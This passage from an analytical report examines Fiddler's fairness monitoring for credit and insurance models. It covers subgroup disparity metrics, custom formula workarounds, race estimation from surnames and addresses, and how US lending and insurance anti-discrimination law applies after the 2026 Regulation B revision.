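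Fiddler defends the ratio by arguing that it "packs a lot of information into one number" and can help developers make a model fairer, for example by requiring a minimum ratio during training. But levelling down is most likely here, because training can meet the requirement by making the best-off subgroup worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) identifies the same risk more generally in methods that enforce equality between groups. The risk is smaller in monitoring, which does not change the model by itself.

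### Two kinds of subgroup bias

A low ratio can have different causes. Compare the lender in the opening example with another whose model penalises women and Black people separately:

| Pass rate | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Min-max ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening example | 30% | 60% | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Separate penalties | 60% | 45% | 45% | 30% | 0.5 |

At the second lender, women lose 15 percentage points and Black people lose 15, so Black women lose 30. In the opening example, neither sex nor race makes a difference by itself, only the combination. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, reserve the term "intersectional discrimination" for this second pattern, in which the effects do not simply add up. They measure it with an interaction term:

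Black women − Black men − white women + white men.

With the pass rates above, this is −0.6 in the opening example and 0 for the lender with separate penalties, although the min-max ratio is the same in both cases.

Kanubala and Valera tested whether existing metrics can distinguish separate biases that add up from bias due to an interaction between attributes. They generated five artificial loan datasets of 10,000 people each: one with no bias, one with bias on a single attribute, one with separate biases that added up, one with only an interaction, and one with both separate biases and an interaction. Scores on the metrics, which included 1 minus the min-max ratio of pass rates, were higher for added-up bias than for the interaction alone, and highest for the two together. The scores also rose when Kanubala and Valera increased either kind of bias on its own, so you can't tell from a high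 score which kind is present.

Kanubala and Valera conclude that such metrics "often fail to detect uniquely intersectional discrimination". Their results don't fully support this, because the metrics did respond to the interaction but could not identify it as one. Their formula for the interaction changes outcomes only for Black women, which shifts the averages for all women and all Black people. By their definition, a purely intersectional bias should leave those averages equal. They also rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 across the datasets, so a score near 0 for the unbiased dataset does not show that the original score was low.

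Kanubala and Valera accept that the metrics "remain valuable" for finding gaps, and recommend adding methods that separate the causes. A customer with two attributes that each have two values could start by calculating the interaction term, though the estimate is imprecise unless the subgroups are large. With 25 people in each subgroup and pass rates near 0.5, its standard error would be about 0.2.

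### Comparing subgroups in the current product

In the current product, customers have to define each subgroup themselves. They could define a segment for Black women as `race == 'Black' and sex == 'woman'`, and with four such segments they could see all four pass rates on one chart.

The formula for the disparate impact ratio also extends to subgroups, because `least` and `greatest` accept more than two aggregates. This part of it gives the lowest pass rate in the opening example:

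```text
least(
  average(if(race == 'white' and sex == 'man', if(Prediction >= 0.5, 1, 0), null)),
  average(if(race == 'white' and sex == 'woman', if(Prediction >= 0.5, 1, 0), null)),
  average(if(race == 'Black' and sex == 'man', if(Prediction >= 0.5, 1, 0), null)),
  average(if(race == 'Black' and sex == 'woman', if(Prediction >= 0.5, 1, 0), null))
)
```

Dividing this expression by the same one with `greatest` gives the min-max ratio. Fiddler lists no FQL function that calls a saved segment, so the customer has to repeat every condition inside the formula. A ratio across 40 subgroups would need 80 averages.

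Customers did not have these functions when Fiddler withdrew the module. Three months later, in September 2024, Fiddler listed only `sum`, `average` and `count` as aggregate functions, none of which can find the lowest of several rates.

A custom metric covers only the subgroups in its formula. If the lender adds a racial category or changes "woman" to "female" in its records, the affected applicants drop out of the ratio without an error message. To catch this, the lender can count the records that match any of the listed subgroups and compare the result with `traffic()`, which counts all records.

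A very small subgroup can also distort the ratio. If the only applicant in one subgroup is refused, the lowest pass rate is 0, so the ratio is also 0. A minimum size for each subgroup would prevent this, but the customer should first test how `least` handles an empty value. The customer should also chart subgroup sizes separately so that the excluded subgroups remain visible.

Long formulas may also be slow. Fiddler warns that complex segment definitions can affect performance, and according to Fiddler's *Product Releases*, a chart query times out after 30 seconds. A customer with dozens of subgroups should therefore test the formula on a full year of data before basing an alert on it.

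## Does this monitoring meet the legal duties of lenders and insurers?

Monitoring can help a lender or insurer meet its legal duties, but it isn't enough on its own. A chart of pass rates may reveal a problem, and saved charts help document that the company checked for one. A company that has to defend its model also needs a business reason for using it, and a lender must tell refused applicants why it turned them down. The legal importance of the ratio between groups' pass rates now depends on the type of loan and the state, because in 2026 federal agencies largely stopped enforcing rules against unintended bias.

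### Fiddler's case to lenders

Fiddler sells fairness monitoring partly as protection against penalties. In *Deliver Responsible AI*, Fiddler tells customers they can "save money from fines and penalties by reducing occurrences", but gives no example of a customer who avoided a fine. It also offers automatic documentation for internal governance and a way to reproduce old predictions when a customer complains.

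Fiddler promises "transparent and fair lending decisions" on its page for lending and trading firms. In September 2025, the page still listed the four fairness metrics as "out-of-the-box", although Fiddler had already withdrawn the built-in module.

The main evidence for these promises is Fiddler's case study *Leading Consumer Lending Platform Delivers Trusted ML Solutions Using AI Observability*. The unnamed lender relies on its models for decisions worth several hundred million dollars a month. Fiddler reports that the lender saved more than 2,000 hours a year and freed one data scientist for other work. These may be the same saving counted twice, since 2,000 hours is about a year of full-time work.

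Fiddler gives no pass rates by race or sex, no example of a bias that the lender found or corrected, and no regulator's opinion. The use cases it lists are fraud detection and customer support. Fiddler writes that the lender can "infer fairness from the mosaic of available data", including limited demographic data, but it doesn't explain how the lender does this or how often the inference is wrong. The lender's head of data science says that its banking partners care a lot about explainability, so the product may help to reassure them, but this doesn't show that the lender complies with the law.

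### Credit law since July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in consumer and business credit, and a set of federal rules called Regulation B implements it. From 1977 Regulation B endorsed disparate impact liability, under which a lender could break the law unintentionally if a neutral practice disproportionately harmed one group. The lender could defend the practice on the grounds that it met a legitimate business need that less unequal means could not reasonably meet as well.

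The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, removed the disparate impact doctrine from it. The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), appeared on April 22 and took effect on July 21. The regulation now reads, "The Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". "Effects test" is the older name for disparate impact.

Intentional discrimination is still illegal, including through a proxy. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* quotes the new official commentary, which allows a claim against a neutral criterion only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people. A lender that used postcodes to avoid Black applicants would still break the law. A low disparate impact ratio might lead an investigator to that lender, but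 proving intent would take other evidence, such as emails or design documents.

The CFPB mainly argues that ECOA's wording does not provide for disparate impact liability. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that antidiscrimination laws include this liability when their text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits their purpose. The dispute is therefore about whether ECOA's text refers to consequences. NCLC argues that Congress modelled ECOA on *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case behind the doctrine, and that regulators under both parties read it that way for 50 years. NCLC is not neutral, because it represents the plaintiffs in one of the two lawsuits against the rule. Long agreement among regulators is also weaker evidence than it used to be, since the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that judges should interpret statutes for themselves. That decision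 helps private plaintiffs too, because a judge who reads ECOA differently from the CFPB need not defer to the agency.

The first lawsuit against the revised ECOA rule began in May 2026 in the federal court in Washington. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), the plaintiffs are two nonprofits and two companies: BLDS, which does statistical analysis for financial institutions, and SolasAI, which develops software. Vendors of fair lending analysis have a commercial reason to want the old rule back, and the revised rule also makes Fiddler's fairness tools less valuable to lenders. The plaintiffs did not ask for a temporary block, so the rule took effect while the case continued.

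The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit in Boston on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. No ruling had been reported in either case by early December 2026.

Other federal agencies have also moved away from disparate impact since an executive order in April 2025 told them to drop it from their rules and enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate impact claims in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

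### Home loans and state law

Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact liability under the Fair Housing Act. The Act covers loans to buy or improve a home and loans secured by one, such as home equity lines. The Supreme Court confirmed this liability in 2015, so an agency can't abolish it by changing its own rules.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has proposed removing its disparate impact regulations, which would leave the question to the courts (HUD, 2026). The title of a note by the law firm Nixon Peabody, *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026), was overstated, because HUD still described the removal as a proposal seven months later.

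A Fair Housing Act case typically has three stages. The plaintiff first shows that a policy causes an unequal effect. The lender can then defend the policy as serving a legitimate purpose. If the lender succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory policy would serve the same purpose. The monitor's ratio is relevant only to the first stage, and it isn't enough to complete that stage because the Supreme Court requires the plaintiff to identify the policy that causes the gap.

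State law matters most for credit cards, car loans and student loans, which the Fair Housing Act generally doesn't cover. NCLC finds credit discrimination statutes in every state except Mississippi, though not all of them cover unintended effects. It names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

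The Massachusetts attorney general's office alleged that Earnest Operations, a student loan company, had not tested its models for disparate impact, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The office brought the case under the state's consumer protection law, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, so the change to Regulation B does not remove the basis for similar cases. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million but denies the allegations, as ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) notes.

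Besides a payment, the terms require Earnest to test all its AI underwriting models for fair lending, write policies for their use and set up an oversight team, according to *Disparate Impact Lives Massachusetts Attacks AI in Lending*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings. Earnest may no longer use a school's rank or its cohort default rate, which is the share of the school's former students who default on their loans. Because that rate measures other students' defaults, the model can mark down a Black applicant whose own finances are sound if Black students are more likely to attend schools with high default rates.

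Fiddler's product could help with the testing by charting pass rates and alerting the oversight team. But it might have missed the automatic rejection of noncitizens before underwriting, which the settlement also bans. Suppose 200 noncitizens apply, a filter rejects 140, and the model approves 36 of the remaining 60. If the lender sends Fiddler only the model's predictions, Fiddler would show a 60% pass rate for noncitizens. The true rate is 36 in 200, or 18%. To get the true rate from Fiddler, the lender would have to send a record for every application, including those that never reached the model.

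### "The only legal metric available"

In its current documentation, Fiddler tells customers that "disparate impact is the only legal metric available" and that the other metrics are "not yet codified in US law". This confuses the disparate impact ratio with disparate impact liability. To decide whether a practice creates liability, a court considers the cause of the gap between groups, the reason for the practice and the alternatives, as well as the calculated ratio.

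The four-fifths rule comes from employment guidelines issued in 1978. Credit law took the disparate-impact doctrine from two Supreme Court employment cases, decided in 1971 and 1975. The former commentary on Regulation B referred to a "disproportionately negative impact" but gave no numerical threshold. Even before the 2026 change, a ratio above or below 0.8 did not by itself determine whether a lender had complied with ECOA.

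The rule of thumb can also miss large gaps when a lender approves most people. If it approves 96% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.94, far above the threshold. But a plaintiff would probably start with the refusal rates, and the second group's is 10%, two and a half times the first group's 4%.

Disparate impact and demographic parity compare the same pass rates, so it does not make sense to call only the first a legal measure. A customer could reasonably treat the disparate impact ratio as a warning sign that lawyers and regulators recognise, but Fiddler describes it in a way that encourages customers to treat it as a legal test.

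### Missing data on race and sex

Many lenders don't have the protected attributes needed to calculate any of these metrics. Regulation B generally bars them from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. For home loans, however, lenders must collect some of this information (CFPB, 2017). For other credit, the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity*, a 2003 rule, kept the ban but allowed lenders to collect the data for a self-test of their compliance. The 2026 rule did not change what lenders may ask. Lenders may ask for an applicant's age, so metrics for age are easier to calculate.

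Lenders without data on race often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial make-up of people who have the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives. For each race r,

P(r | surname, area) ∝ P(r | surname) × P(area | r),

where ∝ means that the results still need scaling to add up to 1. Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black people in the country but only 1 in every 10,000 white people. The two products are in the proportion 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 1.2 to 0.6, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is two thirds.

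Mistakes in these estimates can move the ratio either way. As an invented example, take 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants, and suppose the method assigns 200 of each to the wrong race:

| | Pass rate, Black | Pass rate, white | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 45% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Estimates, if the mistakes are unrelated to approval | 48% | 57% | 0.84 |
| Estimates, if approval and the estimate both depend only on neighbourhood | 40% | 65% | 0.62 |

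In the second row, the mistakes mix the two groups and make them look more alike, so the ratio rises above 0.8 and no alert goes off. In the third row, the model approves 40% of people in one neighbourhood and 65% in the other. The method labels everyone in the first neighbourhood Black and everyone in the second white, so it measures the gap between neighbourhoods and exaggerates the gap between races. Weighting people by the estimated probabilities, instead of assigning each person to one race, does not reliably solve either problem.

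Fiddler's product would calculate the ratio the same way from estimates as from applicants' own answers. The customer has to keep track of which it is using, and should preferably check the estimation method on mortgage applicants, whose answers it has.

Keeping the results also carries a risk. If a lender saved a year of alerts about a gap between groups and did nothing, a plaintiff could request those alerts in a lawsuit. Regulation B protects some self-tests from disclosure in court if the lender acts on any likely violation it finds. But the protection covers only tests that create information the lender couldn't get from its loan and application files, so charts built from ordinary loan records would probably not qualify.

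### Justifications and alternatives

A fairness metric measures a gap between groups, but not whether the lender has a good reason for it. To justify the gap, the lender might show that the input behind it predicts repayment, that this holds within each group, and that the model loses real accuracy without that input. Fiddler's charts of performance and of each input's influence can help support this argument, but someone still has to make it.

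The search for a less discriminatory alternative takes more work. The lender trains several versions of the model, with different inputs or settings, and compares both their accuracy and their effects. The figures below are invented:

| Model | Default rate among approved applicants | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| In use | 5.0% | 0.72 |
| Without the school's default rate | 5.1% | 0.83 |
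| Without the school's default rate or the applicant's income | 7.4% | 0.86 |

The second model costs the lender very little and removes much of the gap, so a plaintiff would ask why the lender did not use it. The lender could more easily defend not using the third. A monitor attached to the current model supplies only the first row. Fiddler's product could calculate the ratio for the other two models if the lender built them and sent in their predictions. Their default rates would be less certain, because the lender has no repayment data for people the current model refused.

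HUD objects to this kind of exercise in principle, arguing that disparate impact liability forces organisations to pay for impact analyses and pushes them to consider race, perhaps to the point of balancing outcomes by race. Its argument concerns organisations it funds, but the same reasoning would apply to lenders. The objection is strongest against a lender that sets different cut-offs for different races, which would be intentional discrimination. It is weaker against a lender that removes the school's default rate from its model for everybody, since the same model then assesses every applicant.

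In Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, one law firm advises creditors to keep using disparate impact analysis despite the federal changes, because they can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

### Reasons for each refusal

Regulation B also gives refused applicants a right to specific reasons, and the 2026 rule did not change this. A lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low. A group's pass rate can't supply the reasons, because two women in the same group may have been refused for different ones. In the Earnest case, Massachusetts alleged that the company's notices lacked specific reasons.

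Fiddler sells separate tools for explaining individual predictions. One method, Shapley values, divides the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change each one makes to the score.

Suppose the average applicant scores 0.60 and a refused applicant scores 0.35. The refused applicant's income alone would lower the average score to 0.50, and their debts alone would lower it to 0.40. Income takes off 0.10 if added first and 0.05 if added second, an average of 0.075. Debts take off 0.20 or 0.15, an average of 0.175. The two contributions add up to the full difference of 0.25, and debts are the main reason for the lower score.

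The order of the reasons might change with the reference score, depending on whether the lender compares the applicant with the average applicant or with those it only just approved. The lender must also turn the names of inputs into reasons the applicant can understand.

FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies technology in finance, worked with researchers from Stanford's business school to test how well such diagnostic tools produce the information lenders need for refusal notices, fair lending and model risk management. FinRegLab lists the study among related publications on *Fiddler Labs*, its page for a podcast interview with Fiddler's chief executive, Krishna Gade. The summary on that page does not identify the tools or give results for any vendor, so it is not evidence that Fiddler's explanations are accurate.

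### Insurers

Fiddler's page on lending and trading does not mention insurance, where the duties come mainly from the states. Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, restricts how insurers use outside consumer data and the algorithms that depend on it. Under the law, an insurer discriminates unfairly if the data or algorithms it uses correlate with a characteristic such as race or sex, their use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic, and that outcome goes beyond what the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs, can reasonably explain.

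A comparison of premiums would therefore be only a start. Suppose group A pays an average of $1,000 a year and claims $700, while group B pays $1,200 and claims $840. Claims are 70% of premiums in both groups, so costs may explain the higher price. If group B claimed only $700, its share would be 58% and the insurer would have more to explain. In the current product, a customer whose records contain both figures could write the share for group B as

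```text
sum(if(applicant_group == 'B', claims, 0))
/
sum(if(applicant_group == 'B', premium, 0))
```

Colorado also requires insurers to govern and document their use of such models. It applied this requirement to life insurers in 2023 and extended it to private car and health insurers in October 2025. A 2023 draft of its testing rule for life insurers would have required them to estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, and to run further tests if approval rates for racial groups differed by a statistically significant five percentage points or more. Approval rates of 90% and 84% could have triggered those further tests, although their ratio of 0.93 easily satisfies the four-fifths rule.

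New York's insurance regulator set out a fuller process in Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024. An insurer should check for disproportionate adverse effects, look for a legitimate and fair explanation of any it finds, and then search for a less discriminatory variable or method. The regulator lists the ratio of favourable outcomes, odds ratios and tests of statistical significance among the possible measures, and encourages insurers to use more than one.

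In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, issued a more general model bulletin that states can adopt as guidance. It calls for insurers to have a written programme for governing, testing and documenting AI systems, and encourages tests for bias without prescribing a metric or a threshold. Fiddler's charts and alerts could form part of such a programme, but the insurer would still have to decide which gaps are unfair and what to do about them.
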